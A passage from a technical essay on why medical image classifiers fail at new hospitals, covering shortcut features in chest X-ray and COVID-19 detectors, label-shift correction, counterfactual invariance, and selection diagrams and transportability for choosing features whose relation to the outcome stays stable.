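When the disease was equally common at the training hospitals, the network did equally well on images from those hospitals and from Indiana. As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the disease, the network did better on images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. Its scores in Indiana fell, but their confidence intervals overlap, so it is less certain that the network became worse there in absolute terms.

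### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so that any visible difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and the negative NIH images. It did very well on held-out images from the same collections but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A detector trained on the Valencia images, where both classes came from the same region, also did poorly on the first dataset.

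Simpler networks had the same gap, so the complexity of the networks didn't explain it. The gap was also the same when only patients with visible signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, so it wasn't due to a difference in what the label meant.

They also swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

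Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every such shortcut, because some of them work there too. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognize a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, at new hospitals as well. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both places, a detector can pass the external test partly by recognizing men.

### Newer results

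Models still lose accuracy at new hospitals, although not always. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports losses of up to 24% in specificity, the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients it correctly flags, stayed above 85% in most external tests. A change in prevalence alone can't explain the loss in specificity, because specificity is calculated only from healthy patients.

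In *Benchmarking knowledge distillation for lightweight pneumonia detection*, a network had an AUC of 0.95 on X-rays of children from Guangzhou but 0.75 on images from a competition run by the Radiological Society of North America. The 0.95 is little evidence of transfer, because the training images come from the same Guangzhou collection. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* compares images from a critical-care dataset with outpatient images from the US Veterans Health Administration and finds little loss on unseen datasets, except for a few labels. Differences between study years were larger, so a model may also deteriorate over time without being moved to another hospital.

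Bigger datasets have not removed the shortcuts. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that models sometimes exploit text markers and left-right labels in the widely used public datasets CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* says that more data does not necessarily help. Newer models that learn from images together with their written reports may make the problem worse. According to *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026), images and reports from the same source can share regularities unrelated to disease.

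Researchers can look for some shortcuts before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each test for one kind of shortcut. The networks showed that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a dataset put together by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Such checks are not yet routine. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, for example, reports an external test of a COVID-19 classifier at one centre but acknowledges the lack of a targeted check for shortcuts.

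### A causal graph for the X-ray

The following graph contains the main elements of these studies:

hospital → disease → findings in the lungs

hospital → markers in the image

The first arrow exists because hospitals admit different patients. "Markers" covers everything about the image that depends on the hospital but not on the disease, such as tokens, contrast and file compression. The model's only input is the image, which contains both findings and markers.

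A new hospital can differ in disease prevalence, in how its markers relate to the disease, or in both. Unlabelled images from the new hospital are enough to correct for a change in prevalence, but may not be enough to correct for a change in how the markers relate to the disease.

### When only the prevalence changes

Suppose the disease is more common at one hospital than the other, but sick patients' images look the same at both, and so do healthy patients' images. This is label shift. Take an X-ray sign with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, like the medical test in the earlier example. When half of all patients are sick, a patient with the sign has a 90% probability of disease. At a prevalence of 5%, 4.5% of all patients are sick and have the sign, while 9.5% are healthy and have it, so the probability falls to 4.5/14, or 32%.

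Zech and colleagues set the threshold of the model trained on both hospitals' images so that it caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases at each site. At Mount Sinai, 49% of the images it flagged were pneumonia cases, but in Indiana only 1.3% were. Most of this difference is due to the lower prevalence of pneumonia in Indiana. Even with the same sensitivity and specificity as at Mount Sinai, fewer than 2% of the images flagged in Indiana would have been pneumonia cases.

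Label shift does not change the AUC, which compares one sick patient with one healthy patient. So prevalence can't explain why the NIH model's AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The patients there were probably sicker, since most of the images were portable scans of people too unstable to go to the radiology department. The label also meant something different, because Zech and colleagues counted an image from Mount Sinai as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

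Under label shift, the new prevalence can be calculated without a single diagnosis from the new hospital. Call it π*. The share of new patients with the sign is

0.9 · π* + 0.1 · (1 − π*).

If 14% of the images have the sign, π* = (0.14 − 0.1)/0.8 = 5%. With a sample of 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error for π* is about 2.7 percentage points, assuming the sensitivity and specificity are known exactly.

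The same method works for any number of outcomes and any classifier f. Let C be the matrix with entries C_ij = P(f(X) = i given Y = j), which held-out source data are enough to estimate. Let q_i be the share of target images that f puts in class i, and let p* be the vector of target prevalences. Then q = C · p*, so p* = C⁻¹ · q. By Bayes' rule, the corrected probabilities are

P*(Y = j given x) ∝ P(Y = j given x) · P*(Y = j)/P(Y = j),

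rescaled to add up to 1. For the sign, the odds of disease were 9 to 1 at a prevalence of 50%. Multiplying them by (0.05/0.5)/(0.95/0.5) = 1/19 gives 9 to 19, which is again 32%.

The correction requires that:

- P(X given Y) is the same in source and target.
- Every outcome that occurs in the target also occurs in the source.
- C is invertible. For a single sign, this means that sick and healthy patients don't have it equally often. If the two rates are close, small sampling errors in q become large errors in p*.
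- The probabilities that we correct are the true ones for the source, so the original model has to be well calibrated.

With these conditions, labelled source data and unlabelled target data identify the target-optimal predictor.

The first condition is hard to check, though. If the sign's specificity at the new hospital is only 85%, then 18.75% of patients will have the sign, and the formula will give a prevalence of 11% instead of the true 5%. Nothing in the data would look wrong, because any share of patients with the sign between 10% and 90% fits some prevalence. A continuous score allows a partial check, since the distribution of scores at the new hospital should be a mixture of the source distributions for sick and healthy patients.

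The condition often fails. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, studied a model that recognizes skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on patients from two US states and tested it on patients from Colombia, where the largest gap in accuracy between age groups rose from 1 to 13 percentage points. The Colombian patients were older, and 3 of 27 skin conditions differed in prevalence even after adjusting for age and sex. The images also differed between patients with the same skin condition, age and sex, so correcting for prevalence would not have been enough.

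### Why training uses markers

Now add a marker to the example. North hospital has a prevalence of 45% and uses round tokens. South has a prevalence of 5% and uses square ones. An engineer pools equal numbers of images from both. The true probabilities of disease in her data are:

| | Round token | Square token |
|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 88% | 32% |
| Sign absent | 8% | 0.6% |

A model that uses only the sign errs on 10% of these images. Using the token as well lowers the error rate to 7.5%, because patients with a square token are probably healthy even if they have the sign. Ordinary training minimizes average loss, so it produces a model that uses the token. The advantage is just as large on new images from North and South, so this isn't overfitting.

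The model fails when East hospital, where the prevalence is 5%, buys round tokens. It assigns patients with the sign an 88% probability of disease, when the correct figure is 32%. The label-shift correction does not fix this, because P(token given disease) has changed. The correction estimates East's prevalence at 13% if we apply it to the model's yes-or-no predictions, but gives the correct 5% if we drop the token and apply it to the sign alone.

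Nothing in the pooled data shows that the token is less reliable than the sign. Among sick patients, 90% have a round token, compared with 37% of healthy ones, and within each group the token is unrelated to the sign. A second symptom of pneumonia that occurs in 90% of sick and 37% of healthy patients would produce the same data. The engineer would want to keep the symptom and drop the token. As with the lamps, she can't learn which of the two she has from more data of the same kind, but anyone who has seen a technician place a token can tell her.

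How strongly a model relies on a marker depends on how well the other features predict the outcome. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyzes this exactly for one stable feature and one marker, each with two values. Both outcomes are equally common, and the two features' errors are independent. Li proves that logistic regression with a penalty on large weights follows the marker alone whenever the marker matches the outcome in training more often than the stable feature does. If the stable feature is always right, the model still gives the marker some weight, but never enough to change a decision.

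In Li's simulations, the stable feature is right 77.5% of the time and the marker 90%, so a model with enough data follows the marker. If the marker is right 85% of the time in a new dataset, the model's error is 15%, still lower than the stable feature's 22.5%. If the marker is right only 35% of the time, the same model's error is 65%.

This probably explains much of the X-ray models' behavior. Pneumonia is hard to detect in an X-ray, while the hospital is almost always easy to identify, so recognizing the hospital improves a network's predictions a lot whenever pneumonia prevalence differs between hospitals. In the COVID-19 datasets, the marker predicted the label perfectly, so a network had little to gain from also using the lungs.

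### Counterfactual invariance

One way to describe a model that ignores the token is to ask what it would predict if the same patient had been X-rayed with a different one. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a definition. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the shape of the token, and let X(z) be the image that we would have seen if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

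f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

except possibly on a set of cases with probability zero. DeGrave and colleagues' marker swaps were an approximate test of this property, and their detector failed it.

Usually nobody has two such images of the same patient. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that ordinary data can test, provided that they include Z. The conditions depend on the causal structure:

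- **Anti-causal data**, where the outcome causes the features: f(X) must be independent of Z given Y.
- **Causal data with a hidden common cause** of Y and Z, but no selection: f(X) must be independent of Z.
- **Causal data with selection**, where Y and Z affect which cases enter the dataset but have no common cause: f(X) must be independent of Z given Y, if the association between Y and Z is purely spurious.

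"Purely spurious" means that, once we know Z, the part of X that Z does not affect contains all the information in X about Y.

X-rays are anti-causal data. A model that flags images by the sign alone meets the first condition, because it flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones whichever token appears. But it violates the second condition, because it flags 46% of the images with round tokens and only 14% of those with square tokens. This gap exists because more of the patients at North are sick, so enforcing the second condition would penalize the model for a real difference between the hospitals' patients.

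In Veitch and colleagues' example of causal data, a model uses the text of a product review to predict whether readers will vote it helpful, and the text causes the votes. If people who buy books write more cheerful reviews and also vote more generously, cheerfulness will predict votes even if it has no effect on them. An invariant model must then have the same distribution of predictions for cheerful and gloomy reviews.

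Veitch and colleagues enforce either condition by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows with the difference between the distributions of predictions for different values of Z. For anti-causal data, they compare these distributions within each outcome. The penalty does not guarantee counterfactual invariance, since a model can satisfy the conditions without having it.

They tested the method on Amazon reviews. In an anti-causal task with an artificial marker, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry information about Z. Changing the marker flipped 1.4% of predictions with the right penalty, compared with 2.8% for the best model trained with the wrong penalty. On natural reviews, they swapped positive and negative adjectives. The anti-causal model was more sensitive to these swaps with the wrong penalty than with no penalty. Models with the right penalty were somewhat less accurate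 on data like the training data, but they lost much less accuracy when the association between sentiment and outcome changed.

### When invariance is the best choice

Veitch and colleagues prove two results about new distributions. Both assume that the causal graph and P(Y) stay the same and that only the non-causal association between Y and Z changes, for instance because the mix of hospitals changes.

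For anti-causal data, the invariant predictor with the lowest source risk also has the lowest target risk of all invariant predictors. The same is true for causal data with selection if the association is purely spurious. If the causal data have a hidden common cause instead of selection, the association must still be purely spurious, and the effect of the hidden cause on the outcome must also be additive with that of the features.

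The other result covers all predictors, including those that use Z. Among them, the invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk over these new distributions if two more conditions hold. The association must be purely spurious, and every value of Z that occurs must occur with more than one outcome. The COVID-19 training sets violated the second condition, since each collection contained only one outcome. The penalty doesn't help there either, because it compares patients who have the same outcome but different markers, and the training sets had no such patients.

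We can see the trade-off in the North and South example. Suppose the prevalences switch, so that 5% of patients with round tokens and 45% of those with square tokens are sick:

| Model | Error in the pooled data | Error after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the sign and the token | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| Uses only the sign | 10% | 10% |

Dropping the token makes the model 2.5 percentage points worse if nothing changes, but protects it against the switch. If round and square tokens remain equally common, the model with the token is better whenever fewer than 10% of the patients with square tokens are sick. So an engineer who will use the model only at North and South, and who expects the patients there to stay much the same, should keep the token.

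Requiring invariance can also discard information that is useful at every hospital. Suppose a scanner's contrast setting changes how lung shadows look. A predictor that is strictly invariant to the setting can't use any part of the image that the setting affects, even if that part shows the disease at every hospital. Veitch and colleagues point out that the invariant predictor then need not be the best one, even when judged by worst-case performance.

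### Covariates that influence the disease

Age also affects how an X-ray looks, but unlike a token it affects the risk of disease. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, show that a model should then use the covariate instead of ignoring it. Call the covariate V. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y given X, V) ∝ P(X given Y, V) · P(Y given V).

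If only the age distribution changes, neither factor on the right changes, so the probability on the left stays the same. But P(Y given X) generally changes, because it averages over age. The prevalence usually changes too, which violates the assumption in Veitch and colleagues' results that P(Y) is constant.

Blaas and colleagues simulated this with a binary covariate, V, and one numerical reading, X. In their first scenario, a high reading suggests disease when V = 0 and health when V = 1. They trained models on data in which V was 1 for 40% of patients, then varied this share. The model that used both X and V remained optimal throughout. The model that used X alone deteriorated, and it did worse than guessing when V was 1 for more than 80% of patients. A model trained to make its internal representation independent of V wasn't reliably better than the one that used X alone.

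In their second scenario, the disease affected the reading much more strongly than the covariate did, and all the models performed about equally well. In the third, V was only spuriously associated with the disease, as the token is. Neither the model with V nor the model without it was robust, and either could perform better depending on the numbers. The invariant model did slightly better than the model that used X alone.

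They also used real data, about 22,000 ECGs with the patients' ages. They raised the share of patients over 74 in the test set from 25% to as much as 90% and checked that the rate of each diagnosis within each age group stayed roughly constant. Adding age to the model helped slightly for some diagnoses, such as heart attacks, and did not reduce the AUC for any. The benefit of including a real cause can therefore be small in practice, even when it should be included in theory.

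Some shortcuts are worth removing even though they are stable and accurate. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues note that many of the NIH images labelled with a collapsed lung show a tube. A model that relies on tubes may score well at every hospital that treats the condition this way. Removing tubes from the images would lower its measured accuracy at all of these hospitals, but the emergency department patients who most need the diagnosis don't have a tube yet.

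## Three classifiers and a causal diagram that tells which will carry over

The X-ray examples needed a separate argument for each feature to conclude that a model should ignore the token, use the patient's age and perhaps not be given the chest tube at all. With a causal diagram, we can use one test to find which sets of features keep the same relation to the outcome after a given change. In the example below, the classifier that does best on new data uses an effect of the outcome and none of its causes, so keeping the causes and dropping the effects is not always the right choice.

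### A lamp with ten switches

Jalaldoust and colleagues compare three classifiers on an invented system of binary variables. They give the variables no meaning, but a stairwell lamp fits them well. Ten switches, C₁ to C₁₀, control the lamp Y, and flipping any one of them changes its state. A hidden fault H inverts the lamp 20% of the time. An indicator W reports the fault, with some errors. A monitor Z shows the state of the lamp 90% of the time and otherwise shows the indicator by mistake. As equations,

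Y := C₁ ⊕ … ⊕ C₁₀ ⊕ H
W := H ⊕ N_W
Z := Y with probability 0.9, and W otherwise

where all the noise terms are independent. The switches and the indicator behave differently in the two sources and the target:

| | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a switch is on | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Probability that the indicator is wrong | 1% | 2% | 50% |

One classifier predicts that the lamp is on if an odd number of switches are on, and reverses that prediction when the indicator shows a fault. It is wrong exactly when the indicator is wrong. Another classifier uses only the switches, which are the measured causal parents of Y, and is wrong exactly when the fault occurs.

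The last classifier simply predicts Y = Z. It errs when the monitor shows the indicator and the indicator differs from the lamp. Both W and Y contain H, which cancels out, so they differ when an odd number of the eleven independent bits C₁, …, C₁₀ and N_W equal 1. If p₁, …, p₁₁ are the probabilities that each bit is 1, then

P(odd number of ones) = (1 − (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂) ⋯ (1 − 2p₁₁))/2.

In the first source, W and Y differ with probability (1 − 0.98 · 0.8¹⁰)/2, or 44.7%, and the error is a tenth of that, about 4.5%. In the second source and in the target, at least one bit is a fair coin, so the product in that formula becomes zero. W and Y then differ half the time, and the error is 5%.

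The table gives the exact errors, with the figures that Jalaldoust and colleagues print in brackets:

| Classifier uses | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches and indicator | 1% (1%) | 2% (4%) | 50% (49%) |
| Switches | 20% (20%) | 20% (20%) | 20% (20%) |
| Monitor | 4.5% (3%) | 5% (5%) | 5% (4%) |

The printed figures may come from simulated samples, which would explain the differences. Either way, anyone who chose the classifier with the lowest source error would get one that does no better than chance in the target.

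The monitor classifier can only be wrong when the monitor shows the indicator, which happens 10% of the time whatever the switches and the indicator do. Its error in the target therefore stays at or below 10% as long as the monitor works as before. The error reaches 10% when all the switches are off and the indicator is always wrong. In that case, the classifier that uses the switches and the indicator is wrong every time. Jalaldoust and colleagues' numerical search put the monitor classifier's worst-case error at about 5%, but this example shows that figure is too low.

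### The selection diagram

A selection diagram starts from the causal graph that the source and target share. It has an extra selection node, written Δ here, with an arrow to every variable in the shift set. For the lamp, the shift set consists of the switches and the indicator:

Δ → C → Y → Z
Δ → W → Z
H → Y
H → W

No model can use H, because nobody measures it, but it belongs in the diagram because it links the lamp to the indicator.

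An arrow from Δ to a variable allows that variable's mechanism to differ between the two populations but doesn't require it to. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) formally defines a missing arrow from a selection node, such as Δ, to a variable as the assumption that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations. Our diagram has no arrow from Δ to the lamp or the monitor, so it assumes that their mechanisms don't change.

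Researchers have also long used these diagrams to decide whether the effect of a treatment in one population can be worked out from an experiment in another. *External Validity* (2015) gives a procedure for this. Prediction is simpler in one respect, because it involves no intervention and requires only P*(Y given some features).

### The graphical test

The test asks whether information can flow from Δ to Y once we know the features. A path is any route along the arrows of the graph, in either direction. Whether a set of features closes a path depends on the variables in its interior:

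- At B in A → B → C, or in A ← B → C, the path is closed if B is in the set.
- At B in A → B ← C, where B is called a collider, the path is closed unless B or one of its descendants is in the set.

A path is closed if at least one point on it is closed. A set of variables d-separates two others if it closes every path between them. A feature set S is invariant if it d-separates Y from Δ.

We can treat Δ as a variable that equals 0 in the source and 1 in the target. P(Y given S) in the source is then P(Y given S and Δ = 0), and in the target it is P(Y given S and Δ = 1). When S d-separates Y from Δ, Y and Δ are independent given S in every model with this graph, so these probabilities are equal. Researchers call this d-separation condition S-admissibility.

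Three paths matter for the lamp:

- Δ → C → Y is closed only if S contains all ten switches.
- Δ → W ← H → Y is closed as long as S contains neither W nor its descendant Z.
- Δ → W → Z ← Y is closed as long as S does not contain Z.

So the only set that passes is the ten switches by themselves. Adding the indicator opens the path through the collider W. The indicator's report is evidence about the fault, but the strength of that evidence depends on how reliable the indicator is, which may have changed.

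The same test gives every entry in the table for the blood-pressure clinic. For example, a new home monitor adds the arrow Δ → R. The path Δ → R ← Y is then closed for a model that uses only the dose and open for any model that uses the reading R.

The lamp's monitor fails the test, although the monitor classifier works well. P(Y given Z) does change. When the monitor shows "on", the lamp is on 98% of the time in the second source and 95% of the time in the target. The change is too small to affect the best yes-or-no guess. Passing the test guarantees that the conditional probabilities stay the same, but a classifier can have a low error even if they change.

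*Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2024) shows that, under covariate shift, a summary of invariant features may not be invariant itself. Suppose that in both the source and the target, 10% of patients with only symptom A are sick, and 90% of patients with only symptom B are. A model that uses only the number of symptoms can't distinguish these two groups. Among patients with one symptom, the share who are sick could be anything between 10% and 90%, depending on how common each symptom is in the target. This matters for neural networks because they learn their own summaries of their inputs.

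### What the converse needs

If a set fails the test, two different conclusions might seem to follow, and only one of them holds without further assumptions.

Suppose we know the diagram but have no labelled target data. If a path from Δ to Y is open given S, then P(Y given S) differs between source and target in some of the models that fit the diagram, so we can't simply carry the source value over. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim state this in lecture slides as a theorem that P(Y given S) is certain to be the same in source and target if and only if no path from Δ to Y is open given S.

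Even if P(Y given S) is the same in data from both distributions, S may still fail the test, because an effect can travel along an open path and cancel out. In the lamp example, suppose every switch is on half the time in the source, and only C₁ changes, to 70%, in the target. The lamp is on half the time in both, because the other nine switches still randomize its state. The empty set is therefore invariant in these data, although the path Δ → C₁ → Y is open. If C₂ changes later as well, the lamp is still on half the time, but if all ten switches move away from 50%, it generally isn't.

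Faithfulness is the assumption that rules out such coincidences. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) defines a graph and a distribution as faithful to each other if every conditional independence in the distribution corresponds to a d-separation in the graph. To infer invariant sets from data, researchers also need data that show the relevant changes. In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) require that any dependence of Y on the changes, given the chosen features, show up as a shift in the average outcome between the observed environments. If two environments used the same home monitor, the clinic could not learn from them what happens when it buys a new one.

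### Why the causal parents are safe but often not the best

If Δ has no arrow to Y and the features include all of Y's causal parents, the parents pass the test. Conditioning on them blocks every path from Δ that reaches Y through a parent, and a collider blocks every path that reaches Y through one of its effects.

When some causes are hidden, the measured parents may or may not pass the test. The ten switches pass, even though the lamp has a hidden parent, because none of the changes affect the fault. In the earlier treatment example, the path Δ → severity → recovery stays open when nobody has recorded severity. If the doctors' policy changed instead, the path Δ → treatment ← severity → recovery would open once the model used treatment as a predictor.

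The parents are often a poor choice even when they are safe, because they leave out effects of Y whose mechanisms have not changed. Suppose a nurse at the clinic also measures each patient, with Q := Y + N_Q and a noise variance of 1. The clinic then replaces the home monitors with cheaper ones whose noise variance is 9. Models trained on the old records have these mean squared errors:

| Features | Old home monitors | New home monitors |
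|---|---|---|
| Dose | 1 | 1 |
| Dose and nurse's reading | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dose, nurse's reading and home reading | 0.33 | 1.22 |

The nurse's reading is an anti-causal feature, just like the home reading, but it belongs in the model because its mechanism stays the same.

When there are no hidden common causes and the mechanism of Y is unchanged, the largest set that passes the test has a simple description. It contains every feature except the children of Y that are in the shift set and all descendants of those children. (A child of Y is a variable with Y among its causal parents.) To see why this set is invariant, write the joint distribution of Y and the remaining features as a product of mechanisms. Only the factors that contain Y affect its conditional probability, so

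P(Y given the remaining features) ∝ P(Y given its parents) · ∏ P(child given its parents),

where the product runs over the remaining children of Y. None of these mechanisms is in the shift set, so the result is the same in source and target. If the distribution is also faithful, every invariant set lies inside this one, as Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, point out.

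We also don't need the whole set, because the formula involves only the parents of Y, its remaining children, and the other parents of those children. Pfister and colleagues call this smaller set the stable blanket. The other parents can improve the prediction even if they are unrelated to Y. For example, if the size of the nurse's cuff affects her reading, a model that includes the size can correct for it. The stable blanket contains everything useful for prediction when no mechanism changes, and it shrinks to the causal parents when every feature's mechanism may change.

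Kühne and colleagues prove that the best predictor based on the stable blanket is at least as good, in every permitted target, as any predictor that avoids the excluded features, including the best one based on the parents. They apply this to people who change their own features in response to a model, such as drivers who choose a different car to get a lower premium. If the drivers want the lowest prediction and weigh it against the cost of changing their cars, the stable blanket again does at least as well as the parents. For some other goals the parents can do better, because the drivers react differently to different models.

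The guarantee doesn't cover predictors that use the excluded features, and some of these are better. In one of Kühne and colleagues' examples, Y is a fair coin and X₂ is an effect of Y whose mechanism may change in any way. X₁ always equals Y when X₂ = 0 and differs from Y with probability p when X₂ = 1, and this rule never changes. The stable blanket excludes X₂ because its mechanism can change, and X₁ because it is a descendant of X₂. That leaves the blanket empty, so the best we can do with it is guess. But predicting Y = X₁ is wrong with probability at most p in every target. This works for the same reason as the monitor classifier, though this example has no hidden variable.

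When there are hidden common causes, there may be no single largest set of features to use. In a four-feature graph from Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's slides, {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₃, X₄} each allow good predictions, but all four features together do not. They join m copies of this pattern to get 2ᵐ maximal sets among only 4m + 1 variables. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) extends the stable blanket to graphs with hidden variables and feedback loops, but leaves open how to find the best set from data.

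### Taking each factor from a different source

So far, a set S was useful only if P(Y given S) was the same in source and target. The label-shift correction for X-rays did not require this, because it combined P(X given Y) from the source with a prevalence from the target. A transportability procedure generalizes this approach by rewriting the target quantity as a combination of factors and, for each factor, looking for a source that shares the mechanisms behind it.

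Take a disease Y that depends on a patient's age A, and a test T for it, so that A → Y → T. Two hospitals have labelled data, and a third, the target, has none. All three may have patients of different ages. They also differ as follows:

- East and the target have the same risk of disease at each age, but use different tests. The selection node for East points to A and T.
- West and the target use the same test, but the disease is rarer at West. The selection node for West points to A and Y.

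We want P*(Y given A and T). By Bayes' rule,

P*(Y given A, T) ∝ P*(Y given A) · P*(T given Y, A).

For the first factor, A d-separates Y from East's selection node, because conditioning on A closes the path through A and a collider blocks the path through T. We can therefore use East's P(Y given A). For the second factor, Y and A together d-separate T from West's selection node, so we can use West's P(T given Y, A). This equals P(T given Y), because age affects the test only through the disease.

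Suppose that 20% of older patients are sick at East and 5% at West. Both tests catch 90% of sick patients, but East's test is also positive for 40% of healthy ones and West's for only 10%. Among older patients with a positive test, the probability of disease is

- 0.2 · 0.9/(0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.4) = 36% at East,
- 0.05 · 0.9/(0.05 · 0.9 + 0.95 · 0.1) = 32% at West,
- 0.2 · 0.9/(0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.1) = 69% at the target.

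A model trained on pooled data from East and West would put these patients' probability of disease between 32% and 36%, however large the dataset, and would classify them as healthy, although most of them are sick at the target hospital. No feature set S has the same P(Y given S) at all three hospitals, so a method that looks only for invariant sets would find none.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested the approach in a simulation with two sources and four features, where only one feature was a cause of Y. A model trained on the pooled data did barely better than random guessing in the target, even with more data. A model that used only the cause, which was the best invariant choice, did better. The model that combined factors from both sources did best once the source samples were large enough, but it had the advantage of being the only one given the selection diagram.

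A transportability procedure is sound if every formula it returns is correct, and complete if it returns a formula whenever one exists. If a complete procedure returns no formula, the target quantity is not identifiable from the available information. For example, suppose the target hospital buys a test that neither East nor West has used. A test that catches 90% of sick patients and one that catches 60% would both fit everything we know, but they lead to different values of P*(Y given A, T), so that quantity is not identifiable. Score-TR, the slides' procedure for feature sets, is both sound and complete.

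Completeness is relative to what the diagram can express. A diagram shows which mechanisms may change, but not by how much or in what form. The clinic in the first section, for example, also needed to know that only the monitor's noise level had changed. Even when the best predictor can't be identified, it can still be possible to draw some conclusions, such as the 10% limit for the lamp's monitor.

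### Reusing a mechanism with new inputs

These selection diagrams assume that each variable has the same causal parents in every domain. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim drop this assumption in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, which is where the earlier digit-subtraction example comes from. In that example, the outcome is X₁ − X₂ in the source domain and X₃ − X₂ in the target domain, with noise that is zero 91% of the time.

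If we drew all three digits as parents of Y, we would have to say that the mechanism of Y differs between source and target, and the test would reject every set of features. But only the first input has changed. A model trained on the source can learn the subtraction as a function

μ(y; a, b) = P(Y = y given X₁ = a and X₂ = b),

and the prediction for a new case is then μ(y; x₃, x₂). With enough source data, the most likely digit is correct 91% of the time.

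Jalaldoust and Bareinboim claim that no subset of the digits is invariant, but whether this is true depends on how the digits are distributed, which their example doesn't specify. If the three digits are independent and uniform, then Y is uniform in both distributions, and it stays uniform given any single digit, or given X₁ and X₃ together. All these sets are therefore invariant, though useless for prediction. The claim also fails if X₁ and X₃ have the same joint distribution with X₂, because P(Y given X₂) is then the same in both distributions. Reusing the subtraction works whether or not the claim holds.

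Mechanisms can also be chained. Suppose the source data contain two numbers and noisy versions of their maximum, minimum and difference. The target outcome is the two numbers' greatest common divisor, which is not in the source data. Euclid's method finds it by repeatedly replacing the pair with the smaller number and the difference between the two. Starting from 6 and 4, the pairs are (4, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 0), so the answer is 2. Someone who knows this method can learn the three operations from the source data and chain them to predict the target outcome.

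The number of steps in Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's chain depends on the operations available. With subtraction, it grows in proportion to the range of the numbers. If the source also contains remainders after division, it grows only with the logarithm of the range. The length matters most when nobody knows the recipe and an algorithm has to find it using some labelled target cases, since longer chains generally need more labelled cases.

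### Where the diagram comes from

All these results require someone to supply a causal diagram. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) leaves this to the investigator, who starts with a causal graph that holds for both populations. The investigator then adds the causes of the outcome whose distributions differ between the populations, and every path from the selection node to the outcome that neither the timing of events nor expert knowledge can rule out. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) illustrates the procedure with a toy example based loosely on a Finnish trial of ways to prevent cognitive decline. In the example, accounting for high blood pressure and the gene variant APOE-ε4 is enough.

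Such knowledge is easier to get for ten clinical variables than for a photograph, whose pixels are not variables in any causal theory. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim concede in *Adapting, Fast and Slow* that knowledge of the graphs and the shared mechanisms is rarely available in practice. In their 2024 paper, they consider replacing the diagram with the assumption that any mechanism shared by all the sources is also the same in the target. This is convenient, but it can't justify everything a diagram can. For example, the mechanisms for the disease and the test both differ between East and West, so the assumption alone gives no reason to expect either mechanism to be the same in the target.

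An investigator who is unsure whether an arrow belongs in the diagram can add it, because every extra arrow weakens the assumptions. But weaker assumptions also support fewer conclusions. If the engineer allows for a change in the lamp's monitor, the 10% limit on its error no longer holds, since a new monitor might show the opposite of the lamp's state. If Δ points to every variable, including Y, no feature set passes the test.

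Data can sometimes show that a causal diagram is wrong. Kühne and colleagues experimented with a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which sensors at three positions measure light from a source with adjustable colours. Its designers published a partial causal graph. If that graph were complete, the infrared sensors would be independent of one another given the colour settings, and so would the visible-light sensors. Statistical tests rejected this in most of the training environments. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden cause that affects all the sensors, such as background light. The stable blanket contained only the colour settings under the original graph, but it also included two of the sensors under the corrected graph, and the model that used them had a lower error.

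That mistake reduced accuracy somewhat, but the model based on the colour settings was still robust. Omitting an arrow from the selection node can do much more harm. If the engineer forgets that the lamp's indicator may change, the switches and the indicator together will pass the test, and she will choose the classifier that errs 50% of the time in the target. She could notice the problem by comparing her two sources, since this classifier errs twice as often in the second as in the first. With data from only one source, she would have no warning.

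## What can be guaranteed when the best prediction is not identified

The lamp's monitor classifier errs at most 10% of the time in every target that fits the diagram, even though the diagram does not determine its exact error. Jalaldoust and colleagues generalize this reasoning. They call a target quantity, such as a classifier's error, partially transportable if the source data and a selection diagram together bound it from above, and they show how to find the lowest bound that is certain to hold. One of their examples, the "bow model", has only two observed variables and two sources, and the same rule does well in both.

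### Two reassuring sources

The paper's variables have no meaning, so suppose that X records whether a person takes a preventive drug and Y whether the person falls ill. The drug may affect illness, and a hidden cause H, such as general health, may affect both. In the first source,

X := A ⊕ H
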